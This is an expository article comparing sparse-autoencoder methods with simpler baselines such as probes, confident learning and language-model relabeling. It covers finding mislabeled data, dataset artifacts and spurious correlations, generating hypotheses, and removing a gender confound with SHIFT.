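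Memorization also doesn't explain the result very well, because the test used held-out sentences. Memorizing individual wrong labels wouldn't help a probe reproduce the wrong labels of new sentences. If logistic regression tends to match the CoLA label on held-out disputed sentences, those labels must follow some pattern. Either CoLA's errors are systematic, or many of the disputed labels are right and the language models are wrong.

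### How good are the reference labels?

At least some of the disputed labels look right. The third sentence on the latent's list, "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did," moves a verb phrase to the front for emphasis, which is literary but normal English. The second sentence uses the same construction. CoLA labels both as grammatical, but the vote marked them as ungrammatical. The latent may respond to any unusual word order, and the language models seem to have made a similar mistake. If the latent and the vote share this bias, scoring the latent against the vote makes its score too high.

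The prompt probably added to the problem. In the published version, Subhash and Josh asked for correct grammar and proper punctuation, such as a period at the end of a statement. CoLA's labels concern sentence structure, and some of its sentences lack a final period, so a well-formed sentence could count as mislabeled because of its punctuation. The latent's top sentence, a statement that ends in a question mark, could fail for this reason alone. Subhash and Josh acknowledged that the results were sensitive to the prompt. When they asked only about acceptability, the models accepted sentences without periods. Subhash and Josh considered this a basic mistake, though it arguably wasn't one for CoLA's purposes.

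The human check gives a rough estimate of how many of the models' disputes are wrong. If people disputed these 1,000 labels at the same 13% rate, they would dispute about 130, while the models disputed 250. Even if all 130 were among the 250, people would side with CoLA on the other 120, nearly half of the models' disputes. I would therefore treat 25% as the share of sentences worth checking, and the true error rate as probably much lower.

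Newer work on language models as judges of factual accuracy also found that their errors can be lopsided. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), changing the prompt mainly reduced false positives for the commercial models, but pushed the small Llama-3-8B toward false negatives. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared GPT-5 mini with human labels on 1,853 answers to factual questions and found 95.3% agreement. In 83 of the 87 disagreements, the model rejected an answer that people had accepted. The comparison also left out 147 answers that the model first rejected and then accepted on a second check, so its first judgments may have been even stricter. A similar strictness about grammar would create the kind of disputes that latent 369585 predicts well.

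### From an advantage to none

The forum post had claimed that SAE probes generally have an advantage when labels are noisy. Subhash and Josh trained probes on 1,024 examples, flipped some of the labels at random and tested the probes on clean data. With 30% of labels flipped, SAE probes outperformed logistic regression on more than 40% of datasets. With more labels flipped, they outperformed it on more than 60%, and by larger margins.

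Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the test on all 113 datasets at 11 noise levels, with 0% to 50% of labels flipped. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any level, and the result on Llama-3.1-8B was the same. They chose both methods in advance because validation labels with the same flips are unreliable for deciding which method is better.

Both versions compared SAE probes with logistic regression, so a new kind of baseline doesn't explain the reversal. Several other things changed, however:

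- The collection grew from just over 60 datasets to 113. In the first version, the largest gains came from tasks about whether a text contains a certain phrase, for which an SAE often has a closely matching latent. The final collection has 21 such tasks. If all of them were in the first version, their share fell from about a third to 19%.
- The first version used 100 latents from an SAE with a million, while the paper used 128 from an SAE with 16,000. The smaller dictionary may lack very specific latents, although the paper found that dictionary size made little difference on average under ordinary conditions.
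- The first version emphasized how often SAE probes won, and the paper emphasized the average difference. A method can win often and still lose on average if its losses are larger. According to the paper's appendix, the SAE probe still had the higher AUC in many cases, but struggled as noise increased.

Nobody has tested these changes separately, so it isn't clear which of them mattered most.

The grammar case changed for a simpler reason. The researchers inspected the plain probe's output in the same way, listing the sentences labeled grammatical that logistic regression most confidently classified as ungrammatical. The list included "Rub the cloth on the baby torn" and "Susan hopes herself to sleep", and it led them to the same conclusion, that CoLA contains wrong labels. Only the sentence about tobacco is in the top five of both lists, so the two methods may find different errors. None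 of the plain probe's five is a fronted verb phrase, and all are at least very odd. Five sentences are too few to rank the methods, but they show that finding errors in CoLA doesn't require an SAE.

An average over many datasets can hide gains on some of them. Goodfire, an interpretability company, later reported that SAE probes detected personal data better than other methods under label noise. This is compatible with the 113-dataset result but covers only one application. The random-flip experiments also did not test systematic errors, for which latents should, in theory, be most useful.

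### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (2019) introduced a widely used method for finding label errors without an SAE. The method splits the data into parts, for example four, trains a classifier on three of them and predicts the labels in the fourth. It repeats this for each part, so every example's prediction comes from a classifier that didn't train on that example and can't have memorized its label.

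The method then needs to decide how confident a conflicting prediction must be. If $X_j$ is the set of examples with label $j$ and $\hat p(j \mid x)$ is the predicted probability of that label, the threshold is the average

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat p(j \mid x).$$

An example with a different label is suspect if its predicted probability for $j$ is at least $t_j$. For example, if the sentences that CoLA labels ungrammatical have an average predicted probability of 0.7 of being ungrammatical, a sentence labeled grammatical is suspect when its own predicted probability of being ungrammatical is at least 0.7. Counting the suspects for each pair of labels also gives an estimate of how many examples of one class were labeled as the other. The logistic regression list for CoLA is a simpler version of this method.

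*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested confident learning on image datasets with known errors. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, it separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUC of 0.967–0.998. (The latent's 0.76 isn't comparable, because it measures agreement with the CoLA labels themselves.) On CIFAR-100N, a harder dataset with 41.3% of labels wrong, the AUC was 0.925 and the estimated error rate was 34.7%. On photos of food, only 46–80% of the labels it flagged were actually wrong. The study's own method, which examines just the finished model, was more precise on the food photos but estimated an error rate of only 19.2% on CIFAR-100N. Confident learning required training the image model four extra times. With probes on stored activations, the extra training would take very little compute.

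Systematic errors can defeat the method. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed a benchmark of 400,000 scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, ranging from 1.5% for resumes to 31.3% for letters. Rates this uneven suggest that the errors are not random. If most memos of a certain kind are labeled "letter", a classifier trained on the rest of the data learns to call such memos letters, and its predictions match the wrong labels.

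A latent trained without the labels should help here, if the SAE has one that matches the true category. But someone still has to define that category. RVL-CDIP came without definitions, so Larson and Leach had to write criteria before they could count a label as wrong. The same issue arises in CoLA, where someone has to decide whether a missing period makes a sentence unacceptable.

The method's performance also depends on the data. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the performance of even strong confident-learning pipelines varies significantly between datasets and types of noise. It therefore combines several detectors and uses each dataset's characteristics to learn which ones to rely on.

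### Training history

Another group of methods follows a classifier while it trains. They exploit the fact that a network usually learns common patterns before it memorizes exceptions, so a mislabeled example tends to fit poorly for much of the training. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes a prominent version called area under the margin. If $z_k^{(e)}(x)$ is the classifier's raw score for class $k$ after training pass $e$, and $y$ is the given label, the measure is

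$$\mathrm{AUM}(x,y) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\Big[z_y^{(e)}(x) - \max_{k \neq y} z_k^{(e)}(x)\Big].$$

A low or negative value means that another class usually scored about as high as the given label, or higher. To choose a cutoff, *DynClean* (2025) assigns some examples to a made-up class. These labels are certainly wrong, so it flags other examples with similar or lower values as possibly mislabeled.

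Dataset cartography uses the probability that the model assigns to each example's given label. It averages this probability over the training passes and measures how much it varies. Examples whose probability stays low are the main candidates for mislabeling.

Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data filtering methods for training language models*, applied cartography and confident learning to RuCoLA, a Russian dataset modeled on CoLA. Confident learning flagged 18.4% of the 8,524 training sentences, and cartography flagged 14.5%. Most of the flagged sentences were labeled "unacceptable", the rarer label. Removing them lowered the classifier's F1 from 0.664 to 0.626 with confident learning and to 0.644 with cartography. Removing the same numbers of sentences at random lowered it further, to 0.610 and 0.630 respectively. The flagged sentences were therefore less useful than average, but many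 probably had correct labels and were just difficult. Filtering improved results only on a much smaller dataset about whether one text follows from another, where confident learning removed 35% of the examples and raised F1 from 0.644 to 0.658.

All of these methods have trouble telling difficult examples from mislabeled ones. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) found that a classifier remains uncertain about mislabeled images throughout training, but uncertainty alone couldn't separate them from difficult images with correct labels. The study therefore also tracks how well the predictions match the given label over time. Latents have a similar problem, as the fronted verb phrases show.

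### Relabeling with language models

A language model can also label the examples directly, with no classifier to train. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025), three models each labeled the examples, and the researchers kept those whose original label matched the majority vote. A person then reviewed 500 of the others. The researchers considered a dataset high quality if more than half of the original labels reviewed were correct. This procedure allows for the vote to be wrong in most disagreements, whereas the CoLA study treated the vote as right in all of them.

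Relabeling could in principle find errors that confident learning misses. *Adjudicator* (2025) argues that class probabilities are a poor signal for errors that depend on a subtle difference in meaning or on outside knowledge. Its method corrects labels with a group of language-model agents that use a knowledge graph.

The vote on CoLA flagged 250 possibly mislabeled sentences without using a latent. If the vote is reliable enough to serve as the reference, a researcher could use it to look for errors directly. A latent would then mainly save money, because it requires running one small model on each sentence instead of three large ones. The saving is negligible for 1,000 sentences but could matter for a hundred million.

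### The missing comparison

No published study seems to directly compare SAE latents with confident learning, margin methods or language-model relabeling for finding wrong labels. The CoLA experiment comes closest. It includes a plain probe but no cross-validation thresholds or margins, and it uses a language-model vote only as the reference.

A direct comparison would take fairly little work. Researchers could run confident learning on probes trained on the same activations as the SAE, take the same number of suspected errors from each method, and have people judge the sentences by written criteria without knowing which method flagged them. The data should include systematic errors, because cross-validation already handles random ones well.

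## Searching a dataset that has no labels

An unlabeled collection of web pages or chatbot conversations can still contain artifacts. For instance, all the French texts might contain emojis. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses latents as automatic tags for such data. One pass over a document checks it for tens of thousands of properties, including some that nobody thought to look for.

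### Latents as tags

The method needs a reader model, which is a language model that processes the documents so that an SAE can encode its activations. The reader need not be the model that wrote the documents, because the goal is to learn about the texts. Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B from Meta, with an SAE that Goodfire had trained on a million chatbot conversations. If $z_j(t)$ is the activation of latent $j$ on token $t$, the document $d$ gets the value

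$$v_j(d) = \max_{t \in d} z_j(t).$$

The list of these values is the document's SAE embedding. Ordinary embeddings are also lists of numbers, but their individual entries rarely mean anything. A document gets tag $j$ if latent $j$ is active on at least one token, however weakly. This detects a property that appears in only one sentence of a long text, but one stray activation is also enough to produce a wrong tag.

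SAE embeddings can also retrieve documents with a given property. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding returned a text about loops, while the SAE embedding returned a text that kept repeating itself. This is useful to someone who has found one faulty example and wants to find the rest.

Only 61,521 of the SAE's 65,536 latents have descriptions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because Goodfire removed many features related to harmful content, which may explain why the SAE embedding did poorly on the Pile when the query was for sexually explicit text. It scored 0.063, where 1 is a perfect ranking, while an ordinary embedding with an expanded query scored 0.436. For texts in question-and-answer format, the SAE embedding did better, scoring 0.945 against 0.513. Anyone auditing a dataset for harmful content should therefore check which latents are missing.

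### Comparing datasets

To compare two datasets, Jiang and colleagues take each tag and subtract the share of documents that have it in one dataset from the share in the other. This is the difference in means used earlier to rank latents, except that activation strength doesn't count. To find what distinguishes one dataset from many others, they subtract the highest share among the others from that dataset's share.

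They used this to compare how chatbots answer the same prompts. A language model used examples from the data to rewrite the descriptions of the 200 tags with the largest differences, and condensed the descriptions into at most ten hypotheses. A language model then checked each hypothesis against every response. In the baselines, a language model compared the responses to each prompt directly, then summarized or clustered the differences it found.

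On average, the SAE hypotheses described larger differences than those from the clustering baseline, but some of the main findings were the same. Both methods found that Grok-4 offers further help most often, by about 46 percentage points over the next model. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the SAE gave a more precise hypothesis, that responses tend to open with phrases such as "Of course!", with a difference of 51 points. The closest baseline hypothesis, about friendly opening remarks, had a difference of 13 points.

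The language model, GPT-5, did well on datasets with known differences. When asked for the main difference between film descriptions from one genre and those from others, it scored 0.90 for agreement with the true genre, compared with 0.75 for the SAE. On responses rewritten in various tones, GPT-5 scored 0.78 and the SAE scored 0.80. GPT-5 gave one description each time, while the SAE's score was based on its top five latents.

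The SAE method used 2 to 8 times fewer tokens than the baselines. The saving was largest when comparing one model with nine others, which took 3.5 million tokens with the SAE and 25–28 million without it. The SAE tags each response once and reuses the tags, while the baselines process the responses again for every comparison. These figures leave out the compute used to train the SAE. They also count a token processed by the 70-billion-parameter reader the same as one processed by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly cheap Google model, so the saving in money could be different.

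The source of each text is a label here, so a plain probe could also have separated the datasets, but the baselines did not include one.

### Tags that occur together

Within a single dataset, an artifact can appear as two unrelated properties that keep occurring in the same documents. Let $p(i)$ and $p(j)$ be the shares of documents with tags $i$ and $j$, and $p(i,j)$ the share with both. If the tags were independent, $p(i,j)$ would be about $p(i)p(j)$. Normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) measures how far the data depart from this:

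$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}.$$

The denominator is the largest value the numerator can take for a given $p(i,j)$. NPMI is therefore 1 when the tags always occur together, 0 when they are independent, and close to −1 when they almost never occur together.

Suppose 100 out of 10,000 documents have tag $i$, 200 have tag $j$ and 80 have both. The shares are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.008. If the tags were independent, we would expect 2 documents to have both, so the pair is 40 times as common as expected. The NPMI is the natural logarithm of 40, which is 3.69, divided by $-\log 0.008$, which is 4.83. This gives about 0.76.

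A simpler measure is the share of documents with tag $i$ that also have tag $j$, which is 80% here. But this ignores how common tag $j$ is. If tag $j$ were on 90% of all documents, it would also be on about 90% of the documents with any unrelated tag. NPMI, by contrast, can be misleadingly high for very rare tags. Two tags that each appear once in the dataset, on the same document, have an NPMI of 1. With 61,521 tags there are about 1.9 billion pairs, so many such coincidences are likely unless the search sets a minimum tag frequency.

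Most pairs with a high NPMI are uninteresting because their concepts naturally occur together, like "dog" and "pet". Jiang and colleagues compute an ordinary text embedding of each tag's description and drop pairs whose descriptions are similar. In one search, they kept pairs with an NPMI above 0.6 and a similarity below 0.2. They can also drop pairs whose tags are mostly active on the same or neighboring tokens, because these are often a single concept under two descriptions.

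This filter relies on the descriptions, so if one of them is wrong, a trivial pair can look surprising. The filter can also hide a real artifact that links two related subjects. To shorten the search further, Jiang and colleagues remove tags about grammar and generic formatting, which they consider less interesting. But punctuation was the cue in the human-versus-AI data, so someone looking for artifacts might want to keep those tags.

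### Planted correlations

Jiang and colleagues tested the search by adding 10 artificial texts to 990 texts from the Pile. They used three kinds: Croatian texts full of emojis, discussions of baseball rules in slang, and conservative opinions on economics in an academic style. The economics texts contain two correlations, because the subject is paired with both a style and a political position. The SAE search recovered pairs of tags for the planted correlations.

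For the baseline, they gave all the texts to a language model and asked for up to ten correlations between clearly different features. They reshuffled the texts ten times, and the model found a planted correlation in some orders but not in others, even at the setting that removes most randomness from its output. They also split a larger collection of 10,000 texts into ten batches and counted the batches in which the model found each correlation:

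| Planted correlation | 0.2% of texts planted | 0.5% planted | 1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Economics and academic style | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Economics and conservative views | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The language model is unreliable on a single batch, but when 1% of the texts were planted, it found each of the four correlations at least once. A person who read all ten lists, up to 100 suggestions in total, would therefore have seen them all. The SAE search also produces a list that someone has to read. Jiang and colleagues counted a pair as relevant if its descriptions contained keywords chosen for the planted texts, such as "Slavic" and "emoji". This shows that the right pairs were on the list, but not that a person who didn't know about the planted texts would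 have noticed them.

The result also depends on a large reader model and a large dictionary. With Gemma 2 2B as the reader, an SAE with 65,000 latents recovered some of the correlations, but with much more noise. An SAE with 16,000 latents recovered none, probably because it often lacked the necessary latents; for example, none of its latent descriptions mentioned "Croatian" or "Slavic".

On real data, the search linked offensive language to race, gender and religion in a set of internet comments. In the Pile, it linked software to question-and-answer format, a correlation that came from pages in the style of the Stack Exchange forums. Jiang and colleagues write that a language model failed to find similar correlations. However, the language model's list for the Pile, which they also published, pairs programming with question-and-answer format, with an NPMI of 0.84. Its list for the comments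 has nothing as direct as the link between offensive language and race.

### The Tulu-3 case

Jiang and colleagues also searched the data used to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B into Tulu-3, an open chatbot. The data consists of prompts paired with good responses. They tagged the prompts and responses of 10,000 pairs separately, then looked for unexpected correlations between prompt tags and response tags. Tags for math, lists and LaTeX (a notation for formulas) in the prompt were correlated with a tag for "hope" in the response. When they read the examples, they found that responses to math problems often contained the sentence "I hope it is correct".

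They then tested whether Tulu-3 had learned this. They compared prompts with and without "I hope it is correct" in the response, identified five features that might trigger the sentence, and wrote new prompts that varied these features. Tulu-3 produced the sentence mainly when a problem had several parts and involved a character. Some coding prompts with the same two features also triggered it, although the sentence was associated with math in the training data. Meta's chat version of Llama-3.1-8B never produced it.

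The language-model baseline missed this correlation, and its suggestions for the Tulu-3 data were mostly obvious, such as that translation requests get translations. Jiang and colleagues note that the sentence was part of the formatting instructions for the model that generated the data, and that the Tulu-3 paper describes these instructions. Because the sentence is a fixed phrase, counting the most common five-word sequences in the responses would probably have found it too. But those counts would not have suggested that multi-part problems and characters were triggers, and that suggestion led to the discovery about coding prompts.

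### How strong was the baseline?

Jiang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash for most of their language-model work because it was cheap. The correlation baseline also had a hard task, since it had to notice a pattern in about 10 of 1,000 texts in one reading and rank it among its ten best suggestions. A newer model may do better, so the counts in the table don't show the limit of what language models can do. The SAE method can also improve, but each new reader needs a new SAE.

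Changing the procedure might help more than using a newer model. A language model could list the properties of each document separately, and a program could then count how often each pair of properties occurs together and compute NPMI. The counts would be exact and would not depend on the order of the texts. This would take more work than using SAE tags, because the model would have to describe every document and another step would have to merge different names for the same property.

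There is already evidence that the choice of baseline matters when comparing datasets. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for finding differences between the outputs of two models. An improved language-model baseline performed about as well as the SAE method and typically found more abstract differences. This removes much of the SAE method's reported quality advantage on that task, but it doesn't show whether a better baseline would match the SAE method at finding planted correlations.

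### Hypotheses about an outcome

A dataset can also have an outcome for each text, such as the number of clicks on a headline, but no list of features that might explain it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng et al., 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a method for this case. It trains a small SAE, with roughly a thousand latents, on ordinary embeddings of the dataset's texts. A penalized regression then picks a fixed number of latents that predict the outcome, and a language model describes each one. Each description is a hypothesis, for example that headlines get more clicks if they mention surprise.

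Whether the description predicts the outcome as well as the latent does depends on how closely they match. Let $S$ be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a property, ignoring its sign. For outcomes between 0 and 1, Movva and colleagues prove that

$$|S_{\text{concept}} - S_{\text{latent}}| \le \frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\text{recall})}{\min\big(P(\text{concept absent}),\,P(\text{latent inactive})\big)}.$$

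Precision and recall measure the overlap between the texts that contain the described concept and the texts where the latent is active, as a share of each group. Suppose a latent is active on 5% of texts, and the average outcome differs by 0.30 between texts with and without it. If precision and recall are both 0.9, the bound is 0.1/0.95 ≈ 0.105, so the difference for the described concept must be at least 0.30 − 0.105 = 0.195. If both are 0.7, the bound is 0.316, which is larger than 0.30, so the concept may have no difference at all. HypotheSAEs therefore generates several descriptions for each latent and keeps the one that matches it best.

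In the final test, a language model, rather than the latents, marks which held-out texts contain each described concept. A regression then checks which concepts predict the outcome when all of them are included. Movva and colleagues generated 20 hypotheses each for datasets of headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress. Of these 60 hypotheses, 45 were statistically significant, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for the three baselines. One baseline, BERTopic, groups texts into topics, while the other two, NLParam and HypoGeniC, have a language model propose and refine hypotheses.

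HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29 on the speeches, at January 2025 prices. HypoGeniC took almost 10 hours and cost $11.02, and NLParam took 15 hours and cost $69.92, even though both used a smaller sample of the speeches. BERTopic was the cheapest, at $0.19.

The number of significant hypotheses measures variety more than strength. None of the 15 significant hypotheses about headlines had an AUC above 0.58 on its own, although all 20 hypotheses together reached 0.69, against 0.62–0.66 for the baselines. NLParam also found that surprise increases clicks, and both language-model methods found that rhetorical questions reduce them. HypoGeniC ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model at the time. The comparison with word counts is more convincing. An earlier study of Congress identified 300 phrases typical of one party or the other. When Movva and colleagues controlled for these phrases, 28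 of the 33 significant hypotheses from a longer list remained significant.

If the outcome is a class label, researchers can use the same method to look for spurious cues. This is a more careful version of reading a classifier's top latents, and it includes a test on new texts. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the selection step to account for properties the researcher already knows about. Someone who has found that length predicts the label could therefore hold length constant and search for the next cue.

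### Faults in human preferences

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to seven datasets in which people choose the better of two responses. Developers use such data to train chatbots. The SAE's input is the difference between the embeddings of the two responses, and it has only 32 latents, of which about four are active for each pair. A latent's sign indicates which response has more of the property that the latent represents. A regression then estimates how each property affects a response's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

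In data from LMArena, a site where users vote on chatbot responses, refusals were 31 percentage points less likely to win. The examples where the refusal latent was strongest were mostly correct refusals of toxic requests, often paired with an unsafe answer. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the latent was strongest and trained a reward model, which learns to score responses, on the corrected data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (random guessing would score 25%), and its performance on other tests did not change significantly.

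These votes resemble the systematic label errors that can make confident learning fail. But they presumably record what users wanted, so they aren't errors in the usual sense. A person has to decide that a developer shouldn't train on them.

Another dataset contained something more like a spurious cue. Responses that emphasized environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. The examples suggest that annotators disliked these responses because sustainability was irrelevant to the prompt, but a reward model could learn to penalize the topic even when it is relevant.

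The method found more than 1.5 times as many significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, which prompts a language model to explain the choices. Inverse Constitutional AI also missed the problem with refusals. But Movva and colleagues acknowledge that a method based on prompting and clustering, without an SAE, had already found that many LMArena votes conflict with safety. Their best evidence for the SAE comes from replacing it while keeping the rest of the method. With the SAE, an average of 19.6 of the 32 latents had a description that matched them significantly. The average fell to 12.7 when the embedding entries that varied most were used instead, and to 4.9 with principal components, a standard way of summarizing data along a few directions.

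### Known and unknown concepts

The five researchers behind HypotheSAEs also wrote the position paper on SAEs for discovery. In it, Peng and colleagues try to explain why SAEs do well in some studies and badly in others. Their argument has five premises:

- SAEs have lost to simpler methods at tasks where the researcher names the concept in advance. Examples are detecting a given concept in a text and steering a model to talk about it.
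- They have done well at tasks where the concept is the answer, such as finding what predicts clicks or what a model represents while it plans a rhyme.
- The losses have an explanation. An SAE discards information that a probe could use, and there are direct ways to act on a named concept, such as asking a chatbot to mention it.
- The successes have one too. An SAE provides a list of concepts that is short enough to search but rich enough to contain the answer, and the usual baselines do not.
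- Unreliable latents do less harm in discovery, because a researcher can check the suggested concept directly in the data.

Peng and colleagues conclude that SAEs are especially suited to discovering unknown concepts, even if they are less effective for acting on known ones. They don't rule out that SAEs will become competitive for known concepts. A concept is "unknown" in this sense if the researcher can't say beforehand that it answers the question. For example, everyone is familiar with surprise, but a researcher may not know that it predicts clicks.

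The CoLA and human-versus-AI cases are a problem for this argument. Both were discoveries in the paper's sense, because nobody had specified wrong grammar labels or final periods in advance. Yet in both cases the highest outputs of a plain logistic regression led to the same fault. A defender can reply that the researchers already knew what to look for when they tried the regression. That is a good reason not to conclude that the two methods did equally well, but it doesn't show that SAEs did better.

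Sorting texts or tokens by a probe's output gives a list to search, which weakens the claim that baselines don't provide one. The list contains examples instead of concepts, but it was enough when there was one strong cue. The claim is more plausible when someone wants many different concepts at once. NLParam is the baseline closest to a plain probe, since it trains a small network on the outcome and has a language model describe the network's units. It produced about half as many significant hypotheses as HypotheSAEs.

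Researchers can check concepts against the data whether they come from an SAE, a probe, a topic model or a chatbot, so this is not a particular advantage of SAEs. Checking can rule out false leads, but it can't find concepts that the SAE never learned.

For a dataset without labels, the main alternative to an SAE is a language model that reads the texts. Both can discover unknown concepts, so the distinction between known and unknown concepts is not a reason to choose one over the other. Compute may be a reason to choose the SAE, at least for a large collection that people want to search repeatedly, because the SAE has to process each document only once.

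## Removing an unlabeled confound from a classifier

A researcher who finds that AI-written texts end in periods can trim the endings and retrain. Some confounds can't be fixed this way. If every nurse in the training data is a woman, for example, reweighting the examples cannot add male nurses. Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) for such cases. It removes the confound from the model's activations without changing the data, so the classifier has to rely on other information.

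### How SHIFT works

SHIFT starts from a classifier trained on the ambiguous set. In the main experiment, the classifier is a probe on a small language model. Marks and colleagues averaged the model's activation vectors over all the tokens in each biography, then fitted a logistic regression that predicts "professor" or "nurse" from the average. They kept the language model's weights fixed.

The next step is to estimate how much each latent contributes to the classifier's answers. With SAEs at many points in the model, researchers can set any latent to another value and see how the rest of the model responds. Let $m(u)$ be the classifier's loss on a text $u$, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. If a latent has activation $a$ on this text, the indirect effect of changing it to $a'$ is

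$$\mathrm{IE} = m\big(u \mid \mathrm{do}(a=a')\big) - m(u).$$

Here $\mathrm{do}(a=a')$ means holding the latent at $a'$ while the model recomputes everything after it. SHIFT uses $a'=0$, so a positive effect means the loss rises without the latent and the latent was helping the classifier.

The exact calculation takes a separate run of the model for every latent, and the SAEs in the main experiment have about 620,000. A cheaper estimate uses the gradient, which is the slope of the loss as the latent's activation changes:

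$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = \nabla_a m\,\big|_{a}\,(a'-a).$$

One backward pass gives the slopes for all latents. But the slope at a single point can be misleading when the classifier is already confident. Suppose a latent with activation 3 raises the classifier's score for the correct label from 1 to 4. The loss is 0.018 with the latent and 0.313 without it, so the true effect is 0.295. At a score of 4, the slope is only −0.018, so the estimate is 3 × 0.018 = 0.054.

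A better estimate averages the slope over $N=10$ points between the two values:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m\,\big|_{\alpha a+(1-\alpha)a'}\,(a'-a), \qquad \alpha = 0, \tfrac{1}{N}, \dots, \tfrac{N-1}{N}.$$

In the example, this gives 0.33. Marks and colleagues found that the single slope was usually accurate but underestimated effects in the model's earliest layers, so they used the average. They summed each latent's effects over the tokens of a biography, averaged the totals over biographies, and kept the latents above a cutoff.

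A person then examines each latent on this list, looking at passages of general text that activate it strongly and the output words whose probabilities change most when it is ablated. If the latent seems irrelevant to the task, SHIFT sets it to zero in the model and keeps the reconstruction error.

The optional last step is to retrain the probe on the ambiguous set, using activations from the ablated model. The labels are as confounded as before, so if the activations still contained an easily usable gender signal, the new probe would learn it again. Retraining therefore also tests how thoroughly the ablation removed that signal.

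### The biographies experiment

The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a dataset collected from the web. According to *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), the dataset's training portion has 257,478 biographies covering 28 occupations, and its gender labels come from the pronouns in the text. Marks and colleagues used only the biographies of professors and nurses, and their ambiguous set consisted of male professors and female nurses.

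The language model was Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters and was very small even by 2024 standards. The researchers trained SAEs for its embeddings and for every attention layer, feed-forward layer and layer output, using about 2 billion tokens from the Pile. Across all the SAEs, 67 latents passed the cutoff, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. One of these 55 responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made the model more likely to output "husband" and "née". The latents they kept included one for words such as "RN" and "nurse".

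The version of the paper published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025 repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B. There, 46 latents passed the cutoff and the researchers ablated 43. All figures are percentages on the balanced set:

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Worst group, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random latents ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
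| Neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Latents chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

The first three columns of figures are for Pythia-70M. "Profession" is the share of people whose profession the classifier gets right. "Gender" is the accuracy of the same answers when scored as predictions of gender, so 50% means its answers are unrelated to gender. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest profession accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession.

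The first two columns also reveal how the classifier treats people who break the pattern. Let $s$ be its average accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and $e$ its average accuracy on male nurses and female professors. For the latter, a correct answer about profession is a wrong answer about gender, so

$$P = \frac{s+e}{2}, \qquad G = \frac{s+(1-e)}{2}, \qquad e = \tfrac{1}{2} + P - G.$$

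For the original classifier, $e$ is 24.5% and $s$ is 99.3%, so it had learned gender almost perfectly and misclassified about three quarters of the exceptions. SHIFT raises $e$ to 84.5% and retraining raises it to 91.1%, compared with 93.6% for the classifier trained on balanced data. Retraining did not make the classifier rely on gender again, which is good evidence that the ablation had removed most of the gender information a linear probe could use.

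On Gemma-2-2B, ablation alone left accuracy on the worst group at 50%. The same formula gives an average of 74.5% for the exceptions, so if one of these two groups was at 50%, the other was at about 99%. The most likely explanation is that the classifier assigned too many people of both genders to one profession. Removing 43 of the 46 most influential latents presumably shifted its scores, so its cutoff was in the wrong place. This would also explain why retraining was enough to restore the accuracy.

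### How much the controls show

Ablating random latents changed almost nothing, but this is a weak control. The random latents must have come from the full dictionaries, where most latents have little to do with biographies. If they had come from the list of 67, any 55 of them would have included at least 43 of the 55 that the researchers chose, and ablating them would surely have had some effect. The control shows that the choice of latents matters, but not how much the person's judgment adds to the ranking. Ablating all 67, or a random 55 of them, would have tested that.

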